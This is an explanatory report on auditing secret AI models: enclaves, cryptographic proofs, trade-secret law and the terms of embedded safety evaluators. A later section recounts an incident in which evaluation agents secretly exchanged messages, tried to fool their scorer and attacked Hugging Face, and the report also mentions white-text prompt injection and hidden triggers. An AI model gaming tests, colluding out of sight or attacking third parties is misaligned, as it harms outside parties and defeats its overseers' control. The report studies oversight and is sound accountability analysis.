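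The secrecy of the prompts was also weaker than intended. Google would have had to rewrite too much of its software to run the model entirely on open code, so nobody outside Google could inspect all of the code or confirm that it used only approved operations. Google told AVERI, which accepted this. The source code of the enclave's operating system is public, but outsiders couldn't rebuild the system and get the same hashes.

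Google owned the model and operated the cloud. More importantly, it also provided the service that signed and checked the attestation report. The usual argument for enclaves is that an operator and a chipmaker are unlikely to work together against a customer. Here the operator was part of the company that the prompts had to be kept from, and AVERI relied on that same company to confirm that the enclave was genuine. Nothing suggests that Google abused this position, but a regulator who distrusted a developer would want a different company's cloud and a separate verification service.

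OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* gives much the same account as Google's. Neither account is independent, since OpenMined wrote the software and received early funding from Google. Half of the joint technical paper's 30 authors list Google as an affiliation, including Andrew Trask, who also lists OpenMined. The paper describes the set-up but gives no scores, so outsiders can't compare the results with those of an ordinary test.

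"Frontier-class" is also the participants' own description. Epoch AI's *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite (Jun 2025)* dates a preview of the model to 17 June 2025, more than a year before the announcement. The model was a sensible choice for a first attempt, because a small, older model is easier to fit on one processor and would harm Google less if something went wrong.

The pilot showed that two organisations with real secrets were willing to put them in the same enclave. Trask and colleagues say that the main obstacle has shifted from computing cost to the work of negotiating legal agreements and reviewing code. A lender and a regulator would have to repeat that work for each new test, unless they can agree on standard code.

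### Secure multi-party computation

Secure multi-party computation would let the lender and the regulator calculate a result together without special hardware and without either learning the other's numbers. It splits each secret number into random-looking parts that add up to it and gives each side one part.

Multiplying two secret numbers takes more work than adding them, because to add them each side just adds its own parts. Suppose the lender's weight on income is 3 and the regulator's test applicant earns 4 (in thousands of dollars). The two sides want to compute the product without revealing either number.

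They start with two random numbers, a and b, and their product, c. A helper or some extra cryptography has already split all three into parts, so neither side knows any of them. Say that a = 5, b = 7 and c = 35. The two sides combine their parts just enough to reveal the differences 3 − a = −2 and 4 − b = −3. These give nothing away, because a and b could be anything. (Real systems use a kind of clock arithmetic that makes every value equally likely.) The product is then

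c + (−2)·b + (−3)·a + (−2)·(−3) = 35 − 14 − 15 + 6 = 12

Each side works out its part of this sum from its parts of a, b and c. They do the same for savings and debts, and combine their parts only at the end, which reveals whether the model approves the applicant.

This would be practical for the lender's three-feature formula. But a language model with 8 billion weights performs roughly 8 billion multiplications for each word or part of a word it processes. It also makes many comparisons, which are harder to do on split numbers. Bicakci considers the method impractical for large language models because the two sides would have to exchange too much data. He also considers a related method, fully homomorphic encryption, impractical because calculating directly on encrypted data is too slow by several orders of magnitude.

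The method hides the numbers but doesn't verify them. If the lender entered a weight of 2 instead of 3, the regulator would receive a correct calculation for the wrong model.

However carefully the two sides protect the calculation, its results still reveal information about the model. An auditor can copy the lender's formula from about 30 well-chosen decisions. Results from an enclave reveal information too, so the owner and the auditor have to agree on how many results the auditor may take away.

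### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof addresses the problem of the wrong weights. It lets the model's owner convince the regulator that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Here, the statement would be "the model I committed to last January refused this applicant".

The lender first publishes a commitment, which is a hash of its weights together with a random number too long to guess. It can't change the weights later without changing the hash. The lender's rule is so simple that, without the random number, a rival could discover it by hashing "income below $1,000", "income below $2,000" and so on until one of the hashes matched.

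For each decision, the lender then has to prove that the committed weights produced it. In outline, many proof systems work like this:

1. The lender writes the calculation as a series of small equations. For an applicant with an income of $4,000, savings of $500 and debts of $3,000, these include 3 × 4 = 12, 5 × 3 = 15 and 12 + 0.5 − 15 = −2.5. A last step shows that −2.5 is below the pass mark of 15.
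2. It commits to every number in the equations.
3. The regulator, or a hash that stands in for her, picks a random multiplier for each equation.
4. The lender multiplies the error in each equation by its multiplier and proves that the total is zero, without opening any of the envelopes. If every equation is true, all the errors are zero. If even one is false, the total is almost certain not to be.

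The regulator's check can be quick even if the lender's calculation was long. She doesn't have to trust a chipmaker, and she never sees the weights. But she learns only that the committed model made the decision, and a discriminatory model can also produce valid proofs. The method also does little to keep her test secret. Bucknall and colleagues examined two proposals for audits with zero-knowledge proofs and found that both assume the model's owner sees the whole test.

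The owner does most of the computing, because they have to handle an equation for practically every step of the calculation. Bicakci says such proofs exist for selected neural networks but still take too much computation for language models with tens of billions of parameters. A proof for the lender's formula, which has three weights, would be easy.

The idea of using such proofs to hold officials to account goes back at least to *Accountable Algorithms* (2017), a law-review article by the computer scientist Joshua Kroll and six co-authors. The article argued that publishing a program's source code is often neither necessary nor sufficient to show that a process is fair, and can help people such as tax cheats game the system. It proposed that an agency commit to its rule before deciding any cases and then prove that each decision followed the rule, which it called procedural regularity. One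 of its examples was the American diversity-visa lottery, in which applicants cannot tell whether the draw was honest. If the government committed in advance to its program and its source of random numbers, it could prove that nobody had tampered with the draw.

In the SyRI case, the Dutch state couldn't support its claim that its secret model was a simple decision tree. A similar commitment and proof might have allowed it to show that a tree of a certain size had produced its risk reports, without revealing the indicators. The court would still have had to decide whether a secret tree was lawful.

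### Grant applications and a secret scoring rule

Bicakci's design applies the same idea to research grants but uses enclaves instead of proofs. In his example, a funding agency uses a language model to score proposals before a human panel decides. The agency wants to hide its scoring rule from applicants, who might otherwise write for the model instead of proposing good research. But a rejected applicant should be able to ask an appeal board whether the agency used the approved rule.

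The process has five steps:

1. Before the competition, the agency signs a list of hashes, one each for the approved model, scoring rule, prompt and software. It publishes the list in a log.
2. When a proposal arrives, the system hashes the original file. It then removes hidden content, such as white text on a white background telling the model to award full marks. It records anything suspicious and hashes the cleaned version.
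3. An enclave loads the model and the scoring rule, and its chip signs their hashes.
4. The model scores the proposal inside the enclave.
5. The enclave signs a bundle that contains the scores, the time and all the hashes, and the agency stores the bundle in a log that exposes any later deletion.

The appeal board can now compare the hashes in the bundle with the published list. The hashes would differ if the agency had switched scoring rules, and the signature would no longer match if an employee had raised a friend's score afterwards. The board can also hash the applicant's copy of the proposal to check that the agency evaluated the right file.

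The board can do all of this without reading the scoring rule, but it would have to read the rule to judge whether it is fair, because a biased rule's hash would match just as well as a fair one's. Bicakci stresses that attestation proves only which process ran, not that the process was fair or scientifically sound. The agency could show the board the rule in confidence, and the board could then hash that copy to confirm that it was the version in use.

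He also notes that the agency would have a conflict of interest if it maintained the list of approved hashes, and would prefer an independent body to hold it. Cleaning the files is another weak point because it happens outside the enclave.

An agency could also exploit repeated runs, because a language model can give the same proposal different scores each time. If the agency wanted to reject someone, it could score the proposal ten times and log only the worst result. That bundle would pass every check, because the log reveals deleted entries but not runs that nobody entered. The agency could close this gap by fixing the model's random choices in advance, so that every run gives the same score.

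Applicants may also learn more about the rule from their score reports than Bicakci expects them to work out from the pattern of funded proposals, which he thinks will happen only slowly. In his design, the model writes a justification for each score. If the reports include these justifications, they could reveal the rule much as refusal letters reveal the lender's rule.

The design is a proposal, and Bicakci gives no measurements of its speed or cost. But it would need the same kind of hardware as the Gemini pilot, and an agency that already runs its model in an enclave would need little extra computation.

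### Is the sealed model the deployed one?

Even if a regulator tests a lender's model in an enclave, confirms that every hash matches and finds nothing wrong, the lender could go back to using a different model for its customers. Bucknall and colleagues warn that owners may have a commercial reason to do this, because the version that performs best in an audit may not be the one that earns the most.

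Trask and colleagues report no check that the model in the enclave during the Gemini pilot was the one Google offered to customers. A year earlier, Beers and Toner had listed protection against swapped models among OpenMined's future plans.

| Technique | What links the audited model to the deployed one | How the link could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Research interface | Records of the deployed model's decisions | The owner leaves out or alters some records |
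| On-site work | The auditor inspects the servers that answer customers | The owner changes the model after she leaves |
| Enclave for the audit only | Nothing | The owner seals one model and deploys another |
| Enclaves for the audit and for customers | The same hash appears in both | The owner sends some customers to other servers |
| Multi-party computation | Nothing | The owner enters different weights |
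| Zero-knowledge proofs | Each customer's decision comes with a proof that refers to the audited model's commitment | The owner makes some decisions without a proof |

A hash can link the audited model to the deployed one only if the deployed model produces a hash too. Bicakci's design meets this condition because the appeal board checks the same enclave that scored the proposal. An AI company could do the same by running its public service in enclaves and letting customers' software check the hash before sending a question. Bicakci cites work by Microsoft and Anthropic on running language models in enclaves, although that work is meant to protect customers' data and the weights, not to support audits.

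The hash also has to cover more than the weights, because the lender could raise its pass mark without changing them. Bicakci's bundle avoids this problem by including the scoring rule, the prompt and the software. Giving each version of a model an arbitrary number, as Bucknall and colleagues suggest, would also help, because an auditor could then refer to a version without revealing anything about it. But an auditor who has only the number must trust the owner to have assigned it correctly.

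A lender with a small model could prove after the fact that the model made its decisions. It would commit to the model in January and attach the commitment to every decision letter. The regulator would later choose letters at random and demand a proof for each one. If the lender had used a different model for 5% of its decisions, 60 random checks would have about a 95% chance of catching it. The regulator has to choose the letters after the lender has sent them, because otherwise the lender could use the committed model only for decisions it expected to be checked.

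If the public version of a large language model runs outside an enclave, the auditor can compare its behaviour with that of the version she tested inside one. She sends some of her prompts to the public service through an ordinary customer account and checks whether the answers are similar. The developer can then read those prompts, so she can't reuse them as secret tests and should set aside a few for this comparison. If the public version refuses 90% of dangerous requests and the enclave version refuses 99%, 200 such prompts would show the difference clearly. They would not reveal a hidden trigger that the developer had added to only one version.

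Even an honest developer breaks the link whenever it updates the model. Changing one weight changes the whole hash, and nobody can tell from the new hash whether the change was trivial or dangerous. A developer that updates its model every week would need either a weekly audit or an agreed rule about which changes are small enough to wait for the next audit. The auditor would also need a way to confirm that a change was as small as the developer claimed.

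## Proprietary models: trade secrets, rights to an explanation and control of audit reports

A model's owner has to cooperate before anyone can test the model in an enclave or examine it on the owner's premises. A lender can refuse by claiming that its model is a trade secret. The strength of this defense depends on who is asking. A rejected applicant wants the reason for one decision, while a regulator or outside evaluator wants to inspect the model and perhaps publish the findings.

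### What trade-secret law protects

Under the American Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, information is a trade secret if its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret and it has economic value because others don't know it and can't readily discover it by proper means. An EU directive from the same year uses a very similar test. The lender's $5,000 threshold could qualify if only a few employees can open the file and a rival would gain from seeing it. SCHUFA's table of points can no longer qualify because SCHUFA has published it.

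The owner has no claim against someone who discovers the secret independently or by reverse engineering. A rival who works out the threshold from letters that borrowers have posted online probably breaks no trade-secret law. A rival who applies for loans under invented names has a weaker defense, because the American act counts misrepresentation as an improper means.

A trade secret stays protected when its owner shows it to someone who has promised to keep it confidential. The EU directive also leaves in force any law that requires companies to disclose secrets to courts or public authorities in the public interest. So trade secrecy is a good reason to refuse a competitor's request for information, but not a request from a regulator with the legal power to ask.

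### A prison sentence and a secret score

In 2016 the Supreme Court of Wisconsin decided State v. Loomis, a case about a man whose sentencing report included scores from a secret model. Prosecutors had linked Eric Loomis to a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part but pleaded guilty to fleeing the police and driving a car without its owner's consent. COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates how likely someone is to reoffend, rated him high risk on all three of its scales. The judge mentioned the scores when sentencing him to six years in prison. COMPAS's developer, Northpointe, treated how the program weighed its factors as a trade secret.

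Loomis argued that he couldn't challenge a score without knowing how the program had calculated it. The court disagreed, because he could check the answers and public records that went into the calculation, and because the judge had given other reasons for the sentence. But it ruled that judges may not use such scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. It also required sentencing reports to carry warnings with the scores, including that Northpointe kept its method secret and that studies had questioned how the program classified minority offenders.

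Checking the inputs catches only some errors. An applicant who sees that the lender recorded her income as $4,000 instead of $6,000 can have it corrected, but she can't tell whether her address also lowered her score. The warnings don't help much either, because a judge who reads them learns that a score may be unreliable but not whether the one in front of him is. Courts often let one side's expert examine the other side's trade secrets under a duty of confidence. Doing so in Loomis's case would have kept the weights from Northpointe's competitors and given him a way to test them.

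### Specific reasons for refusing credit

Americans who are refused a loan have a stronger right to an explanation than Loomis had. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles them to the specific reasons, and under Regulation B, which implements it, a lender can't answer only that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. The lender has to give the main reasons, and they have to relate to factors it actually used. However, the official commentary says that a lender needn't explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. A lender can therefore write "Income insufficient" without disclosing the minimum income it requires, such as $5,000.

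In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal regulator, applied this to complex models, saying in a circular that a lender breaks the law if its algorithm is too complicated for the lender to identify the specific reasons for a refusal. The circular is guidance, which the bureau can withdraw, but the duty would remain because it comes from the act and the regulation.

The law still leaves the lender some choice about which reasons to give. The commentary describes two ways to pick them from a scoring formula. The lender can look for the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below people who only just passed, or below all applicants. Take the lender's scoring formula, 3·income + 1·savings − 5·debts in thousands of dollars, and the applicant with an income of $4,000, savings of $500 and debts of $3,000:

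| Factor | Her points | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 12 | 18 | 24 |
| Savings | 0.5 | 2 | 4 |
| Debts | −15 | −5 | −7 |

She lost most on her debts when compared with applicants who just passed (10 points, against 6 for income), but most on her income when compared with all applicants (12 points, against 8 for debts). A lender that gave one main reason could defensibly name either. She would need to know the weights and the averages to tell that the lender had chosen the reason it preferred.

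### The Dun & Bradstreet judgment

European law requires more. In February 2025 the EU Court of Justice ruled on a case that began when a mobile phone company refused a customer, known as CK, a €10-a-month contract on the basis of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic involved, and an Austrian court later found that its explanation fell short. The city authority in Vienna then declined to enforce that finding because it thought CK had been told enough, so she went back to court.

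The General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. The Court of Justice held that the company making the decision must explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles "actually applied" to the person's data. A complicated formula would not be enough, because the person couldn't understand it, but it might be enough to tell them how far a change in their data would have led to a different result.

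The words "actually applied" seem to require a faithful explanation, and a SHAP score that merely looks plausible may not meet that standard. The judges also suggested explaining how different data would have changed the result. This is a counterfactual explanation, and an exact one can reveal an entire linear scoring model.

The court dealt with this conflict by sending it to someone who can see both sides:

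1. The customer asks for an explanation.
2. The company replies that some of the information is a trade secret, or that it concerns other people's data.
3. The company hands the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court. It can't simply keep it back.
4. The authority or court weighs the customer's interest against the company's and decides how much she may see.

The ruling also rejected an Austrian provision that generally denied requests for access when a trade secret was at stake, so no general rule of this kind can now decide a request in advance.

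This is close to an auditable explanation, because an official who has the model's logic can compare it with the letter. But the judgment requires only a balancing of interests, not a test, so an authority that only reads what the company sends could miss a false account. The judgment also gives no formula for balancing the interests. Few people will pursue a phone contract as far as CK did, so most secrecy claims will probably go unexamined unless authorities investigate them on their own initiative.

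The right covers only decisions that are essentially automated. In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, the same court held that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision when the lender relies heavily on it, even if an employee formally makes the final choice.

### What the law lets overseers inspect

The EU's AI Act gives regulators their strongest powers over general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task. The European Commission can require a developer to hand over its technical documentation and any other information needed to check compliance. If that isn't enough, or if the Commission is investigating a risk to the EU as a whole, its AI Office can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can demand access through an interface or by other technical means, including source code. The Act doesn't mention model weights here, although "further appropriate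 technical means and tools" seems broad enough to cover them.

In return, the Commission and its experts must keep trade secrets confidential. They may ask only for what they strictly need, and must store it securely and delete it afterwards. The Commission can fine a developer that refuses access up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, but this power dates only from August 2026.

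American audit duties can be much narrower. New York City requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to have an independent auditor check them for bias every year and to publish a summary. The main figure is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If a tool selects 60% of men and 45% of women, the ratio for women is 45/60 = 0.75. The auditor needs only the outcomes to calculate this, so the employer and its supplier can keep the model's details secret.

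California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most capable AI models, mainly requires developers to publish safety documents and report serious incidents. Developers may redact trade secrets from these documents, but they must describe and justify each redaction as far as they can without revealing the secret, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the attack on Hugging Face. Goyal and colleagues explain that the law covers only "critical safety incidents", defined narrowly around death, injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation. OpenAI's agents had been taking part in an evaluation. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November 2026 and that the state's attorney general called the attack one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". In a lawsuit, a court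 can order a company to produce documents that a reporting law doesn't cover, and can limit who reads them. But a lawsuit comes long after the event, so the first outsiders to examine the attack worked on terms they had agreed with OpenAI.

### Six days at OpenAI

The three investigators were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) traces the attack on Hugging Face to ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises on which OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages. Many had exercises that were impossible to solve as intended, so they looked for ways to fool the program they believed would score them. About 700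 joined the attack, apparently mainly to find out how the scoring worked.

The investigators and OpenAI agreed on seven questions. Six covered which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions and how they worked together. OpenAI asked for the seventh, which was whether the exercises had contributed to the behaviour. The question was reasonable, and the answer was largely yes, but OpenAI had an interest in having it asked. The investigators could not examine whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, how training had produced the behaviour, or whether OpenAI's safeguards and planned remedies were adequate.

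OpenAI first invited the investigators for two days at the end of July and gave them about 285 transcripts, which it had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. The investigators pointed out gaps. On a third visit in mid-August, they received 1,196 transcripts, including some they already had. These had been chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the message board. The investigators then picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agent that had written each one. From this they estimated that the agents in their files had written well over 95% of the relevant messages.

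This check was probably the most useful step they took to protect their independence. An owner that selects the evidence can shape the conclusions without censoring anything, and comparing one set of records with another can catch this. They still had to take OpenAI's word that it had not redacted the transcripts, although they saw no sign that it had.

They could not query the internal model behind about 95% of the attacking agents. OpenAI told them it had deactivated and encrypted the model, and that its own researchers couldn't use it either. The model could presumably be decrypted for a supervised test, but the agreed questions were about what had already happened, and the transcripts mattered more for answering those.

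A less obvious limitation was that the investigators gave most of the analysis to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, because many transcripts ran to millions of tokens. Sol is an OpenAI model, and it was also the model behind the remaining attackers, roughly 5% of the total. Wijk and colleagues found that Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had submitted malicious code with a harmless-looking description, and Sol's account did not make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators didn't catch Sol lying but could not rule it out.

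Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) cites these problems as a reason not to treat the work as a complete study. The investigators would probably agree, since they called their answers preliminary. But the shortage of time and reliable tools is a different problem from censorship, and longer access would do more to fix it than a better publication clause.

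### What OpenAI removed and what it influenced

The investigators could outline their scope and terms, but OpenAI could redact anything else that wasn't already public. It limited them to thirty verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning, although their private report to the company had more than a hundred. They paraphrased some of the others and marked each paraphrase with curly brackets. OpenAI also removed some figures and some background on how the main model had been trained and used. A statement at the front says that, apart from redactions noted in the text, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions.

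OpenAI also influenced the report in ways that are harder to trace. It commented on the draft, and in response the investigators corrected errors and changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. In a footnote, Wijk and colleagues say that METR depends on good relations with AI companies. They worried that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders after future incidents, and they say this affected their judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction. They stand by their substantive claims and praise OpenAI for being forthcoming.

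Unlike a quotation replaced by a curly bracket, a paragraph moved from first to fifth leaves no mark that readers can see. The investigators deserve credit for admitting the pressure, which many would have left out, but readers still can't tell how much milder the final version was. The pressure came from wanting to be invited back, not from money, and an unpaid evaluator feels it as much as a paid one. METR took no fee, though it used roughly $400,000 worth of free computing credits from OpenAI.

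A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* blamed OpenAI for the terms and asked for the kind of access the NTSB has. The NTSB, the American agency that investigates transport accidents, doesn't need an airline's invitation. An investigator with that legal power would still have to protect secrets but wouldn't have to worry about being invited back.

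### The dispute in October 2026

After the attack, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said these evaluators should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control". OpenAI agreed that they should have "editorial independence", and its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised them "employee-like access". The principles OpenAI set out for assessors later that month included time to fix problems before publication, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026).

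The companies were less generous in private negotiations. On 13 October, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported, citing two unnamed people, that both had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. They had wanted strict editorial control as late as 5 October, but three days later Anthropic seemed to be softening its position.

Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said it did not accurately describe all of the company's discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, conclusions and publications, but it reserved the right to comment on and approve new evaluators' reports while the two sides got to know each other. OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports, and that it usually redacted confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether major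 redactions had been made.

Reuters had also seen an example of the contracts that AI companies already use with some evaluators, which can bar them from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. Such clauses are normal in business, but they are awkward here because almost everything an embedded evaluator learns is confidential. If the company alone decides what counts as confidential, its promise not to edit conclusions gives the evaluator little protection.

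The companies said they feared that evaluators would carry secrets to rivals. One proposal was to have employees watch the evaluators at work. Another was to bar evaluators embedded at one company from working at a second one at the same time. The second proposal seems more reasonable, although few organisations do this work and the rule would spread them thinly. Observers would protect secrets, but they would also discourage other employees from speaking frankly and would see the evaluators' tests.

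Evaluators had published their own minimum conditions in September, in an open letter that more than 200 researchers have signed, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. It asks for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. The last addresses the fear that Wijk and colleagues described in their footnote. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators with privileged access know they are expected to give something up in return, whether or not anyone says so.

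### What the companies had agreed by the end of November

Anthropic announced its terms with METR two days after the Reuters story. Six METR employees have company laptops, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrowly defined redactions.

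Anthropic is setting up three tiers of evaluators, and only METR is in the top tier. Evaluators in the middle tier learn more than those in the lowest tier and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can publicly challenge. Those in the lowest tier carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, is in the lowest tier and is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report.

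Press accounts differ on what METR can see. According to NDTV, customer data, legally privileged information and the model's architecture are off limits to METR. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* lists the same three as things Anthropic can have removed from a report. METR needs to see the architecture to judge whether leaving it out misleads readers; otherwise it has to take Anthropic's word that nothing in it matters.

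OpenAI followed on 16 November with four organisations, which *Our first phase of embedded assessments* calls pilot assessors. Apollo Research will look for signs that models secretly work against their developers. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will check the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests, which look for faults such as deception. METR will study the company's largest reinforcement-learning run, in which a model learns from scores on its attempts at tasks. Goodfire, an interpretability company, will analyse models' internals, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

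The table compares four sets of terms.

| Assessment | Access | Limits on publication | What the assessors can say about the limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI | Six days, about 1,300 transcripts, long talks with nine researchers | OpenAI could redact anything non-public except the outline of scope and terms | Whether OpenAI removed anything important |
| METR at Anthropic | Six people, close to employee access | No veto, narrow redactions | METR can publicly question a redaction without revealing what it hid |
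| Apollo at OpenAI | Six people for four months, with selected models, training data and records | Redaction of confidential information; limits on using what employees say | How redactions and refusals affect the conclusions |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December, with a handful of models and their raw reasoning text | Redaction of non-public information; no results on internal-only models | Which requests for access OpenAI refused and how much that mattered |

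The OpenAI terms all fall short of what Altman promised. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two seem to be allowed to talk to employees. If an employee who isn't on OpenAI's approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must tell OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for this kind of work exist yet and that it expects the relationships to deepen.

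The rule about unapproved employees is the most damaging of these restrictions. An outsider with millions of files needs someone to tell her where to look, and the person most worried about a problem may be the least willing to let the company know. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi adds that OpenAI had recently dismissed three safety researchers who worked closely on the Hugging Face report, ostensibly for sharing information improperly in an outside collaboration. Whether or not the dismissals were justified, he fears they will make others cautious. One of the three, Mikita Balesni, recalled watching outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access after Altman publicly promised far more.

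### Removing a secret without changing the conclusion

Suppose a regulator examines a lender's network and writes, "The network refuses low earners in the north and approves them in the south, so the lender's rejection letters, which mention only income, are false." The lender may have a fair claim to hide the part about the north and south, which a rival could copy. It has no such claim over the conclusion that the letters are false, which reveals nothing about how to build the model, so it can't fairly strike out the whole sentence as confidential.

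A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that what companies regard as crucial intellectual property can overlap with what an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk. The background that OpenAI removed from the Hugging Face report is an example. Information about how the main model was trained may well be commercially valuable, but it is also of interest to anyone who wants to know why the model attacked another company.

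Apollo's agreement deals with this by limiting the grounds for redaction. Under the terms thezvi quotes, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion, but may not ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. In the lender's case, such a rule would protect the regulator's conclusion but could leave her readers without the evidence for it. When evidence is removed, Apollo can explain how its absence weakens the case. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to describe such conditions an essential part of the pilot.

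Apollo also faces a restriction that a redaction rule wouldn't catch. It can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. This helps keep rumors out of Apollo's reports, but it also means that an employee's account of OpenAI's failings may need OpenAI's confirmation before Apollo can publish it. Apollo may disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something, which at least gives OpenAI a reason not to stay silent.

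Marking each redaction helps only if someone outside the company knows what was removed. METR filled this role when Anthropic published a report on the risk that its Claude Opus 4.6 model might sabotage its work. METR read the unredacted version and publicly assessed the redactions against four criteria, including their scope and whether it agreed with Anthropic's reasons for them (METR, 2026). Readers who couldn't see the redacted passages could at least learn whether an outsider thought they should be hidden.

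A company can avoid even this check by leaving the evidence out of the report. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) covered another Anthropic risk report, which had no redactions for METR to comment on but relied heavily on summaries of internal tests, monitoring and a staff survey. METR saw some of the underlying material through other work and did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave it out. The safeguard would work better if it also applied to omissions, and if the evaluator lodged her first draft with an independent body so that its emphasis could later be compared with that of the version written after the company's comments.

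Delays to publication also need a limit. OpenAI wants time to fix a problem before publication, which is sensible when the report describes a way to attack its models, and software researchers routinely allow this. An agreed number of weeks would provide that time. Without a deadline, a company could postpone an embarrassing finding until nobody uses the model any more.

The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is harder to justify as protecting secrets, because it applies whatever the results contain. About 95% of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on an internal research model, so Transluce's terms would have barred publication of most of what the August investigation found. The unredacted findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which is independent of OpenAI's management but part of the same organisation. Transluce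 can also take disputes about access and redactions to that committee, but its agreement names no court or public authority that could overrule OpenAI, as a court could after the Dun & Bradstreet judgment.

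## Classified models: who may inspect them and what the public learns

OpenAI and Anthropic restrict outside evaluators mainly to protect their business, and a court or regulator can overrule them if the law allows it. Secrecy is harder to challenge when the state imposes it. The penalty for a leak can also be harsher, since an official can go to prison for disclosing classified information, while a lender's employee who leaks its income threshold may face a lawsuit.

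### Three kinds of secrecy

Suppose a customs service works with an intelligence agency to decide which shipping containers to open. The agency could buy a commercial language model and run it on a classified network to summarise reports about a container. Anyone could buy much the same model, but only cleared officials would see the questions, reports and answers. If the agency also trained its own model on intercepted phone calls, it would have to keep the weights secret too. Even when a model will be available to everyone, the government may test its hacking ability before release and classify the tests.

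| Situation | What is secret | From whom | What outsiders can still examine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial model on a classified network | The questions, the answers and what officials do with them | The public, and often the company that made the model | The version on sale |
| Model trained on classified data | Also the training data and the weights | Everyone without a clearance and a reason to see them | Almost nothing |
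| Public model that the government reviews with secret tests | The tests, and perhaps the pass mark and the results | The public, and at least partly the developer | The model itself, once it is on sale |

Researchers can look for faults in a commercial model by testing the version on sale, but they can't find out whether officials use it to choose containers or to choose people for surveillance. Toh (2026), in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, argues that safeguards must cover risky non-public uses of advanced models as well as public releases.

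### How classification changes an audit

The main American rules on classification are in Executive Order 13526, which President Obama issued in 2009. It sets three levels, Confidential, Secret and Top Secret, according to how much damage a leak could do. To see classified material, a person must have a clearance, sign a nondisclosure agreement and need that particular material for official work, a condition known as "need to know".

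Need-to-know rules can prevent an auditor from completing an audit even when she has a clearance. Suppose she is checking whether the container model unfairly singles out shipments from one country. The agency may decide that she needs the list of flagged containers but not the intercepted calls. She could then count the flags by country but couldn't tell whether the calls justified them.

Agencies also divide their most sensitive material into compartments, each with its own list of authorised readers. A model trained on five compartments could reveal material from any of them in an answer, so its auditor should be on all five lists. If an agency has 40 qualified auditors and each list includes a random half of them, only about one (40 × ½⁵ = 1.25) would be on all five.

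Classified networks are isolated from the public internet, which protects the data but slows the auditor down. She can't install a new tool until the network's security staff approve it, and they review anything she wants to take off the network. The investigators of the attack on Hugging Face relied on AI agents to read transcripts. On a classified network, they would have needed an approved copy of the model that runs those agents and enough processors to run it.

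The agency also has to decide how to classify the weights. Under Executive Order 13526, anyone who restates classified information or generates it in a new form has to carry over its classification. The order doesn't mention weights, but models can reproduce passages of their training data, so an agency would be rash to classify a model trained on Top Secret calls any lower. The same applies to the model's answers until someone has checked them. The order also lets officials classify a collection of unclassified facts if together they reveal a sensitive connection that none reveals alone. A model trained entirely on public shipping records could therefore, in principle, be classified.

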